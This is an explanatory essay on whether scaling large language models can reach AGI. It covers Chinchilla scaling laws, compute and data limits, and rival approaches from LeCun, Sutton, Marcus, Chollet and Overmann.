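L is the loss, meaning the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be sure how a sentence beginning "My favourite colour is" will end. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited training text. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the experiments. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

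Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests.

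For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula gives

1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Now suppose a developer makes both the model and the data ten times as large. That takes 100 times the computation, and the predicted loss is

1.690 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

The constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published graph, and found that the formula with the published constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. With the re-estimated constants, the same tenfold enlargement lowers the loss from about 1.97 to about 1.89.

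The new constants support the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla. The published constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio of about 20 also holds despite errors of up to 15% in the reported model sizes.

The value of E is less certain, and it matters a great deal for long forecasts. The re-estimate raises it from 1.69 to 1.82. If the re-estimate is right, no amount of scaling on that data could reach the loss of 1.81 that the published formula predicts after the enlargement.

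The formula describes particular models trained on particular text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that Hoffmann's team got a best size for Gopher's budget of 40 billion parameters with one dataset and fitting method and 73 billion with another. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that predicts the loss of larger models better in most of its tests. Companies also no longer aim for the lowest loss per unit of training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

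### From lower loss to greater ability

Using 100 times the computation removes about half of the removable error. The total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.81, but most of it is E, which no model can remove. The part above E falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

Small improvements in predicting each token also multiply over a long text. The smaller model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and the larger model about 16%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model therefore assigns the actual text a probability about 200,000 times as high.

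What the model has to learn to make those gains may matter more. A small network can learn spelling and common phrases. Patel argues that predicting the next paragraph of a book on evolution requires some grasp of the theory, and predicting the next page of a story requires some grasp of its characters. If models learn the easy regularities first, the last small reductions in loss come from the most valuable kinds of understanding. This is plausible, but nothing in the formula shows it.

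For long tasks, there is a more exact argument. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the compounding of errors that LeCun uses against language models, and turn it round. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with even odds is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases H from 69 steps to 693. The model could then finish tasks ten times as long, though its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point.

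Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models stay accurate over longer tasks. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, so a short test would show little difference between them, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, because accuracy per step dropped as the task went on.

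Lower loss does not guarantee that a model will gain any particular ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data looked better.

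Loss is still a useful guide to ability under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss and pretraining data tend to have the same abilities, even if their designs differ. But companies keep changing their data, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can substantially change a model's performance without extra pretraining. So the scaling law supports a forecast that models will keep getting better at predicting text, but the forecast of AGI depends on a looser observation that better predictors have so far usually been more capable at most things.

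### Tenfold growth a year, and who pays for it

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, which is the product of their rates for cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. The hardware trend has lasted six decades. The rate for algorithms is based on how fast the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network has fallen.

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

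They round this down to 10 to be cautious. The figure for algorithms is the least certain, and a more recent estimate of sixfold would double the total. The value of an algorithmic improvement also depends on the size of the model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much computation for a model the size of GPT-2 (2019), and four times as much for one the size of Google's PaLM (2022).

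At a growth rate of tenfold a year, effective compute increases a hundredfold every two years. If developers put all of it into pretraining, the removable part of the loss would halve every two years under the published formula.

The obvious objection is cost. Patel estimated in 2023 that developers could scale up GPT-4 by a factor of 10,000 before the cost reached 1% of the world economy, so the industry's total spending is a tighter limit than the cost of a single training run. At the present rate of 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips would grow almost a hundredfold in five years. Erdil estimated that the world pays about 128 times Nvidia's early-2025 revenue for work that people can do remotely. Spending on chips could therefore keep growing at this rate into the early 2030s only if AI revenue were by then close to those wages.

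Power is a similar constraint. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the first one-gigawatt sites for a single AI company to be finished in 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If electricity use grew in step with spending, a company with one gigawatt in 2026 would need almost 100 in 2031, about a fifth of what the United States now uses on average. More efficient chips would reduce that, but supplying the power would still be hard. Genewein and colleagues add that as models get bigger, moving data between chips, and between memory and processor, may take up a growing share of the time, so developers would get less out of each chip.

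These limits would slow scaling without stopping it. If spending levelled off tomorrow, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year. That is about 1,800-fold over five years, compared with 180,000-fold if spending kept growing. The faster growth can't last much beyond 2030 unless revenue from AI pays for it, so someone who expects AGI from scaling has a reason to expect it soon. AI that does AI research might also speed up algorithmic progress, but that is a separate dispute.

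### The bitter lesson, and why Sutton doubts LLMs

Supporters of scaling often appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". In his account, researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method that benefits from cheaper computing.

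In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those that encoded human strategy. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover things itself.

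The history is persuasive, but it doesn't establish when AGI will arrive or that every method that uses a lot of computation will work. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from more efficient search. Sutton agrees, saying in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that researchers need sophisticated algorithms, as long as those algorithms improve with more computation.

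Sutton doesn't think LLMs fit the lesson, although they seem to, since they learn nearly everything from data by a general method. In Patel's September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that an LLM learns what people wrote in a given situation, not what happens in the world when it acts, so it can't find out whether an action was good. He also argued that it has no goal, because predicting the next token changes nothing outside the model, and that its weights stay the same when something unexpected happens during use. He therefore sees the internet's text as one more store of human knowledge that researchers have built into a machine. Such knowledge helps a great deal at first, but he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those built on it.

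Patel replied that an LLM could be the starting point for learning from experience. Knowing human text lets it get some answers right from the start, and training can build on those. He noted that models trained this way had already reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which looks like pursuing a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves. He accepted that nothing in principle prevents researchers from starting with human knowledge and adding experience later. But he objected that whenever researchers have done this, they have become attached to the human knowledge and lost to someone who relied on it less. Those few cases are a reason for suspicion, but they can't show that the combination will fail this time. Sutton has since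 co-founded a company to pursue his alternative.

### Scaling after pretraining

Developers have added reinforcement learning, Sutton's specialty, to the models he criticises. After pretraining, they train the models on problems with checkable answers. The method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, since a model that always fails never earns a reward. In 2023 Patel described the expected pattern, in which a model that solves one problem in 100 learns to solve ten, then 90, and moves on to harder problems. His imaginary sceptic replied that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could increase a language model's underlying abilities.

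The following year OpenAI released o1, a model trained in this way to reason at length before answering. It scored about 70% on a set of science questions written for people with PhDs, on which GPT-4 had done only a little better than guessing. Developers could now also use more computation to train for longer on problems with checkable answers, and to let the finished model think for longer about each question. Tools improved results further, because a model that can run a program doesn't have to do long arithmetic itself and can test its code before returning it.

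Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment shows why longer reasoning mattered so much. When they planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards. This also happened with larger models, so scaling up pretraining didn't fix the problem, but models trained to reason before answering were unaffected. The researchers also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. GPT-5, the best model when they ran the test in 2025, managed over 2,100. These results are good evidence for combining scale with other improvements, and they count against relying on scale alone.

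Progress sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change to the few months when reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and longer thinking all arrived, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a test that gives models five attempts at writing code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training may not have targeted those conditions. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling every seven months, but it doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

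Task lengths were still doubling about every four months in mid-2026, so the burst has lasted longer than the LessWrong comment about gigawatt sites implied. The comment had also suggested, reasonably, that the gain might be a one-off because developers had simply raised spending on reinforcement learning until it caught up with pretraining. If so, the burst would bring progress forward by less than a year and then end.

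### Running out of text

Under Hoffmann's rule, 100 times the computation requires ten times the text. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would require about 32 times as much, and people don't write that fast. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Patel's sceptic supposed that an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations to train, and would therefore need about 100,000 times more data than existed.

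That estimate looks much less plausible now. Training runs still use far fewer than 10^35 operations, yet Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs. The sceptic had assumed that progress could come only from the same kind of pretraining on ever more text.

Models can now generate much of their own training material. Retraining a model on everything it writes can make it worse, because the next version learns its errors. To avoid this, developers can select what the next version trains on. If a program can check the answers, they can keep only the correct solutions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess and Go by a similar cycle. It used search to find better moves than it would have chosen without it, then trained itself to choose those moves immediately.

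Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that the world is far more complicated than any simulation of it, so a model trained in simulations will keep encountering things the simulation's designers left out. His co-founder Khurram Javed adds that people still have to decide which data is worth generating. To train a drone to navigate by echo like a bat, for example, experts first have to work out how to simulate echoes. When the interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving companies had trained their cars mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build and correct the simulator.

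This replaces the shortage of text with a shortage of labour, much like the one that Erdil and Barnett's company Mechanize is trying to fill. Building training environments for mathematics and programming takes a modest amount of labour, because results are easy to check. Building them for managing a project or running a business could take far more, and the time needed might then determine when AGI arrives more than the supply of chips does.

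### Whether models only interpolate

Some critics think more data and computation can't help beyond a certain point, because a neural network only interpolates between the examples it has seen. On this view, scaling makes a model more reliable on problems similar to those examples but never enables it to solve new kinds of problems.

Taken literally, the claim that language models only fill gaps between their training examples is hard to reconcile with how well they work. According to Liao and colleagues, if a learner assumes only that similar inputs have similar answers, its error after N examples shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/D), where D is the number of independent ways in which the inputs can vary. With a million examples, the error falls to about 6% of its starting value if D is 5, but only to 76% if D is 50. Text varies in far more than 50 ways, so a model that only filled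 gaps would be almost useless. Language models must be finding patterns that hold well beyond individual examples.

Patel describes a small experiment in which researchers could see this happening. They trained a transformer on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internal state, which means it had learned to keep track of the board.

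Liao and colleagues use their formula to argue that a single model will always perform worse than a team of specialised agents. In their comparison, each agent benefits from the simple structure of its own task, the single model makes no use of structure, and sending each task to the right agent adds almost no overhead. Real models do use structure, so the team's advantage is probably much smaller than the proof suggests. The agents in such teams are usually LLMs, so the proposal is more an extension of scaling than an alternative to it.

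In 2023 it was fair to suspect that models mostly memorised. Patel's sceptic noted that popular tests were full of trivia, and that a model could name Tom Cruise's mother but be unable to identify her son from her name. It is much harder to explain the mathematics of 2026 as memorisation. In October 2026, for example, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Nobody had found a refutation before, so no training text contained one. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof.

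A subtler version of the objection is that models trained on human writing may be able to combine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues discuss this "abstraction barrier", an idea of their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They think a modern model trained only on text from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The recent proofs don't settle this, since they start from concepts that mathematicians had already defined. But human societies took centuries to get from Newton's predecessors to relativity, and hardly any individual has contributed a concept as basic as force. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the barrier might keep a single AI system at roughly human level. A system that did most intellectual work as well as people, but could not have invented calculus, would still count as AGI.

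## The view that a different technology is needed

Critics of today's AI often conflate two claims. The first is that present methods, above all LLMs, can't reach AGI however much companies spend on them. The second is that a different method would reach it more cheaply. Either could be true without the other. If scaling produced AGI next year, the first claim would be false, but a different method might still have reached it for a thousandth of the cost.

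LeCun argues that LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence. In April 2026 he told an audience that hundreds of billions of dollars had gone into an industry that was counting on them to do so, and called this "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He thinks that within five years researchers working on an alternative might at best be convinced they are on a good path. Overmann's argument in *Creating Intelligence* (2026) is mainly about cost. He accepts that deep learning with extra senses, bodies and world models may pass tests of AGI, but he thinks his own brain-like design would need a smaller investment.

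The critics also disagree about what is missing. LeCun thinks LLMs lack a model of the world, while Sutton and David Silver think they lack experience of their own. Gary Marcus and François Chollet want explicit rules and programs, and Overmann objects to the way neural networks learn.

### Predicting encodings instead of pixels or words

LeCun sets out his objections in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He argues that much of what a camera or another sensor records is unpredictable, so training a model to predict all of it achieves little. He also argues that a pure LLM can't plan by working out what different actions would lead to. His third objection is that experts supply many of the answers used in post-training, so there will always be unusual questions that nobody has prepared the model for, and a system that seemed brilliant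 will produce nonsense when asked one.

Predicting every detail is manageable with text, because a model can give a probability to each of the perhaps 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It can't do the same for every possible frame of a video, because there are too many. Even a picture of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A model that has to output a single picture instead will tend towards an average of the possibilities. If a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right, the picture with the smallest expected squared error shows a faint ball on each side, even though the ball can only roll one way.

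So LeCun would have the model predict an encoding, which is a list of numbers that summarizes the scene. He compares this with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Words are also a kind of summary, but LeCun thinks they are the wrong kind for planning. He thinks people search for solutions in an abstract, continuous space, not in language. Text also leaves out a lot of physical knowledge, such as how hard to grip an egg.

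*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his further claim that a child learns more about the world just by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text on the internet. This is probably true of physical knowledge. It is less convincing as an argument about intelligence in general, because children blind from birth take in far less visual data and still grow up to reason as well as anyone else.

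LeCun's design is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA ("embedding" is another word for encoding). Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small one that they built with LeCun. Its training data consists of video frames, for example of a robot arm moving a cube, together with a record of the action taken at each moment. The data contains no rewards and no description of any task. An encoder network turns each frame into 192 numbers, and a predictor network uses these numbers and the action to predict the encoding of the next frame:

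encoding now = encoder(frame now)

predicted next encoding = predictor(encoding now, action)

prediction error = squared distance between the predicted and the actual next encoding

Gradient descent trains both networks together to reduce the prediction error. But the error can fall to zero without the system learning anything. If the encoder turns every frame into the same numbers, such as all zeros, the predictor can always be right by outputting those numbers. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty in training a JEPA.

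LeWorldModel prevents collapse by adding a penalty to the error. The penalty pushes the encodings of different frames to spread out in a round cloud, dense in the middle and thinning evenly in every direction, which mathematicians call an isotropic Gaussian. Checking the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so the training program picks 1,024 random directions, looks at how the encodings are spread along each one, and measures how far that spread is from a bell curve. The average mismatch is the penalty:

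total loss = prediction error + 0.1 × penalty

If every encoding is the same, the cloud is a single point, which looks nothing like a bell curve from any direction, so the penalty is large. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) therefore describes this collapse as impossible by construction. The penalty forces the encodings to vary, but the prediction error is smallest when they vary with something predictable, such as the position of the cube, rather than with flicker in the image.

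To plan, the system encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal. It then generates random sequences of actions, uses the predictor to estimate the encoding each would lead to, and measures how far that is from the goal's encoding. It keeps the best sequences, generates similar ones and repeats the process. Because prediction errors build up over a long sequence, it carries out only the first few actions, then plans again from a new frame.

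Other researchers have found problems with the penalty. According to *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026), such training doesn't produce encodings with the distribution the theory requires, and the penalty can be small even when they are far from it. The penalty still detects total collapse, but the theoretical argument for this shape looks weaker. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) addresses a subtler failure, in which the encodings stay spread out but lose information about causes and effects. Such a model might encode the pattern on the wallpaper and leave out the small lever that opens the door. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, use the actions themselves to prevent collapse. During training, an extra network has to recover each action from the encodings before and after it, which would be impossible if all the encodings were the same. The method depends on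 assumptions about which actions are possible and how much of their effect the camera can see.

The reasoning behind JEPA is also open to objections. LeCun says that predicting pixels doesn't work well, but Maes and colleagues list several models that predict pixels and can simulate games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike. Games are simpler to simulate than a kitchen, but these models do better than one would expect from the 2^10,000 argument, because a model can learn to generate plausible futures without listing them all. LeCun's point about unprepared questions also looks weaker after the mathematical results of 2026, because no expert could have supplied the answer to an open problem. His point is stronger for physical tasks, where there is no proof checker and little relevant text.

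LeWorldModel can only plan over short periods, and it needs recordings that cover most of what can happen, with every action labelled. For longer plans, LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which lower levels predict the next moments in detail and higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. He told Manyika that deciding which level to use for a given problem is "a different story". Planning a year's work on a project would depend on solving this.

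LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which is developing this approach. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) describes the aim as safe and controllable AI that understands the world, keeps lasting memories, and can reason and plan. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Jeff Bezos's investment office. It was less than three months old, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Cathay Capital, one of the lead investors, writes in *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) that the money is for long-term research, hiring around the world and developing reliable systems.

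Other companies also say they are building world models, but they don't all mean the same thing by the term. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs works on models of three-dimensional space, calls it one of the most overloaded in AI. O'Brien's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes LeCun, who calls it a buzzword and says a world model should let an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. A program that makes beautiful explorable scenes may not do that. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported in September that the leading companies, including AMI Labs, were saying almost nothing about their products, and that even some of their partners and suppliers didn't know exactly what the companies were working on.

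### Learning from experience

Sutton objects that LLMs have no goal and never find out what their actions lead to. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, described what they would build instead. They argue that developers have used up most of the best human data, and that data from the internet can't include discoveries nobody has made yet. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that they date the new era from 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by practising on a formal proof system.

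In a set of lecture slides, Sutton describes the move towards experience in four steps. First, the agent needs continuing experience, in which it acts and observes what follows. Second, it needs a goal that can be measured from experience, which is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Third, it works out its present situation from its own past observations and actions, whereas older systems relied on a programmer's description. Fourth, its knowledge consists of predictions about experience. For example, knowing that a door is locked means predicting that pushing it won't open it.

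An agent like this can learn before the final result is in, using a method that Sutton developed in the 1980s called temporal-difference learning. Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and predicts a harvest of 100 kilograms of tomatoes. It waters less for a week, the leaves droop, and it now predicts 90. It doesn't have to wait for the harvest to learn from this, because it can move the earlier prediction a little way towards the later one:

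new prediction = old prediction + step size × (later prediction − old prediction)

With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for watering the greenhouse that way in that earlier state falls from 100 to 99. Over many weeks and plants, the predictions come to show which actions lead to good harvests, and the agent chooses those actions more often.

Companies already apply reinforcement learning to LLMs, but they do so before release and then stop updating the weights. The model practises on separate problems, each of which is scored, and nothing that happens on one problem affects the next. Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn from a single stream of experience that could last for years, in which it might accept worse results for a month to get better results over the year. They also want the reward to come from effects in the world. An LLM that gives advice about fertiliser gets a good score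 if a human rater likes the advice, whereas the greenhouse agent gets its reward when more tomatoes grow. LeCun makes a similar distinction when he describes training on human ratings as a simpler method related to the reinforcement learning used in games.

AlphaProof is only partly an example of what they want. Its reward comes from a proof checker rather than human judgment, but DeepMind built it on a pretrained language model. DeepMind also designed it for mathematics, where an experiment can take a fraction of a second.

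Practice is slower in most of the world, and this is the hardest problem for the programme. A greenhouse might give one harvest a season. An agent that needed a thousand harvests to become competent would take centuries, unless it ran many greenhouses at once or practised in a simulator, which Sutton distrusts. In 2021 Silver, Sutton and two colleagues hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to produce knowledge, perception, language and the other abilities associated with intelligence. *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, from an AI textbook, opens by quoting this passage. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't specify how much experience an agent would need. Evolution also started without human data, and it took hundreds of millions of years. The programme's supporters are betting that better algorithms can shorten this enormously, and the strongest evidence so far comes from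 games and mathematics, where agents can practise quickly.

Learning in use also causes practical problems. In a neural network the same weights serve many purposes, so adjusting them to learn something new can spoil what the network learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Safety testing also gets harder, because an agent that keeps learning may change after the company has tested it. Someone still has to choose the reward, too, and an agent rewarded only for this season's tomatoes might exhaust the soil.

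### Explicit rules and short programs

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at applying a general rule to cases unlike those in their training. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis's argument that recognising statistical patterns isn't enough for robust, compositional generalisation, which means combining familiar parts correctly in new ways.

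In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When then given 1111, the network tended to answer 1110, where a person would have copied the number correctly. The last digit had been 0 in every example, so the network had learned to output 0 there. The weights leading from the last input had never changed, because gradient descent doesn't adjust a weight when its input is 0. The rule "output = input" doesn't have this problem, because "input" is a variable and can stand for any number.

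In the neurosymbolic systems that Marcus favours, a neural network would turn a photograph or a sentence into symbols, such as "the cup is on the table". A second component would store facts and general rules, for example that whatever is on a table moves when someone moves the table. It would apply this rule to the symbols and conclude that moving the table will move the cup. If the symbols and the rules are right, so is the conclusion, and a person can inspect every step.

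Getting the symbols and rules right is the difficult part. A cup also falls if someone tips the table, and may stay behind if someone jerks the table away. The Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, spent decades entering common-sense knowledge of this kind by hand and never produced anything close to general intelligence. The 2001 demonstration doesn't directly apply to today's models. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can learn to copy a token into a position where it never appeared during training. Marcus's broader complaint, that networks are unreliable on unfamiliar cases, needs evidence from current systems.

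Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, starts from a definition. As Bakshi reports, he thinks the mark of general intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience, and not how many skills it has. One way to learn from very few examples is to look for a short program that explains them all. Suppose that a solver sees two examples of one list of numbers turning into another:

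[1, 2, 3] → [6, 4, 2]

[2, 5, 1] → [10, 4, 2]

Suppose also that it has four operations: *sort* (smallest first), *reverse*, *double* (every number) and *drop* (the first number). It tries the shortest programs first. None of the four one-step programs fits even the first example. Among the 16 two-step programs, *reverse* then *double* turns [1, 2, 3] into [6, 4, 2], but it turns [2, 5, 1] into [2, 10, 4], so the second example rules it out. There are 64 three-step programs, and one of them is *sort*, *reverse*, *double*, which fits both examples. The solver can now apply it to a list it has never seen, such as [4, 9, 7], and get [18, 14, 8]. (Two other three-step programs also fit, but they only do the doubling earlier and always give the same answer.)

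The preference for short programs matters because a program could also fit the examples by listing each input with its output. Such a program would give no output for [4, 9, 7]. Storing many examples takes much more space than writing the rule, so a short program that fits them usually captures a real pattern.

The number of candidate programs makes this difficult. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 100^10, or 10^20, ten-step programs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to test them all. AI researchers met the same difficulty long ago. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, which was supposed to solve any problem by search as long as it could check proposed solutions. LeCun says they didn't realise that such a search is usually intractable.

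Chollet proposes letting a neural network guide the search. If the network can narrow each step down to three plausible operations, only 3^10, or 59,049, ten-step programs are left to test, which a computer can do quickly. Chess programs use the same technique to avoid considering every move. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to work on this kind of guided search. Unlike an exhaustive search, a guided search will miss the right program if the network wrongly excludes one of its steps.

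Someone also has to choose the operations. If *double* were missing from the list above, the solver would find no short program, and a human designer who includes the right operations has done part of the thinking. Sutton warns against this kind of help in "The Bitter Lesson". A learner could add to its own list by saving useful programs as new operations, but a longer list makes the search longer. Many ordinary abilities also may not have a short program. Nobody knows one for recognising a cat or for telling whether a customer is annoyed, and neural networks do both well. Program search therefore makes most sense combined with deep learning, which is how Chollet treats it.

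### Learning rules modelled on the brain

JEPA changes what a network predicts, and program search adds another way to learn, but both can still use gradient descent. Researchers who model learning on the brain want to replace it. Adjusting a weight in an early layer by gradient descent requires calculating how that weight affects the final error through all the layers in between, which is called backpropagation. Neuroscientists dispute whether the brain does anything equivalent. In a local learning rule, a connection instead changes according to what is happening in the two units it connects.

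Overmann proposes a particularly simple rule, in which a connection is either on or off. He thinks deep learning lacks the brain's energy efficiency and its ability to keep learning, often from a single experience. In his design, an idea is a small set of active units, typically ten out of a thousand or more, and the design stores links between these sets.

A large hidden layer sits between the input units and the output units, with one hidden unit for every possible pair of inputs. A miniature version has inputs 1 to 5 and outputs *a* to *d*. To store the link from {1, 2, 3} to {*a*, *b*}, the system switches on the connections from the hidden units for pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 to both *a* and *b*. It then stores a link from {3, 4, 5} to {*c*, *d*} in the same way, using the pairs 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5.

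Now suppose the input is {1, 2, 3, 4}, where the 4 is a mistake. Each active pair votes for the outputs it connects to. The pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 together give *a* and *b* three votes each, the pair 3–4 gives *c* and *d* one vote each, and the pairs 1–4 and 2–4 have no connections. The outputs with the most votes win, so the system recalls {*a*, *b*} despite the error. The two memories share input 3 but no pair of inputs, so storing the second did not damage the first.

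At a more realistic size, with sets of 10 out of 1,000 inputs and 5 out of 500 outputs, storing one link switches on at most 225 of about 250 million connections, and the system can use the link immediately. Gradient descent would usually change nearly every weight a little, many times. In Overmann's example, any seven of the ten inputs are enough to recall the answer. With six, the memory returns nothing, which he considers a protection against made-up answers.

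But recalling things is only part of intelligence. In Overmann's memory, the connections into the hidden layer are fixed and only those leading out of it learn. Deep networks are powerful largely because their middle layers learn which features to detect, whereas his memory relies on separate encoders, many of them designed by people, to turn an image or a sound into a set of active units. He hopes that compact systems built from such memories will show basic language ability, and he calls a "minimal viable AGI" a realistic research goal, though he has not yet built one.

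His cost claim is also hard to assess, because he gives no estimate for either side of the comparison. He notes that the core algorithm fits into 50 lines of code, but that is as poor a guide to the cost as the length of Karpathy's 200-line file. The design would not benefit from GPUs. To run well at scale, it would need chips that compute inside their own memory, and his ideas for those chips are hypothetical.

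The brain shows that general intelligence can run on little energy. At about 20 watts, a brain uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, about a third of what an American household uses in one year. This supports the view that much more efficient methods exist. It doesn't show that finding one would take few resources, since the 20 years don't include the evolution that produced the brain's design. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, also expects a fairly compact brain-like algorithm to overtake LLMs, though his argument doesn't depend on Overmann's rule.

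### How far LLM systems are absorbing these ideas

Defenders of the present approach can accept much of this criticism and still doubt that a rival technology will win, because developers can add the missing abilities to LLMs and have already added several. Reasoning models, which practice through reinforcement learning, try out and check possible solutions. Agents write short programs, run them and discard those that fail, which is a loose form of program search guided by a language model. They also pass calculations to ordinary software that follows exact rules. In 2025, Marcus argued that models that do this had vindicated the neurosymbolic approach.

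LeCun concedes part of the point. He told Manyika that some systems now have an LLM produce many candidate answers while a second network rates them and picks the best. He calls this a "very primitive form" of search and says that such systems "are no longer pure LLMs". That description is fair, but if a system stops counting as an LLM whenever it gains a missing ability, the claim that LLMs can't reach AGI becomes nearly impossible to refute. Supporters of scaling can protect their own claim in the same way, by counting any system that contains a transformer as a success.

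The proposed alternatives also borrow from language models. LeWorldModel, which trains on a single GPU in a few hours, consists of two transformers, the architecture that most language models use. AlphaProof began as a language model.

Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, goes further and argues that no single new architecture can produce AGI. He lists 23 requirements that he thinks can't be reduced to one another, drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Two of them are that an agent's symbols must connect to things in the world and that the agent must be able to take part in institutions with rules. The list is a useful reminder of how much the word "general" covers. But even if the requirements are distinct, one method might meet many of them at once. Models learned grammar, geography and programming from the same training on text, though none of these reduces to the others.

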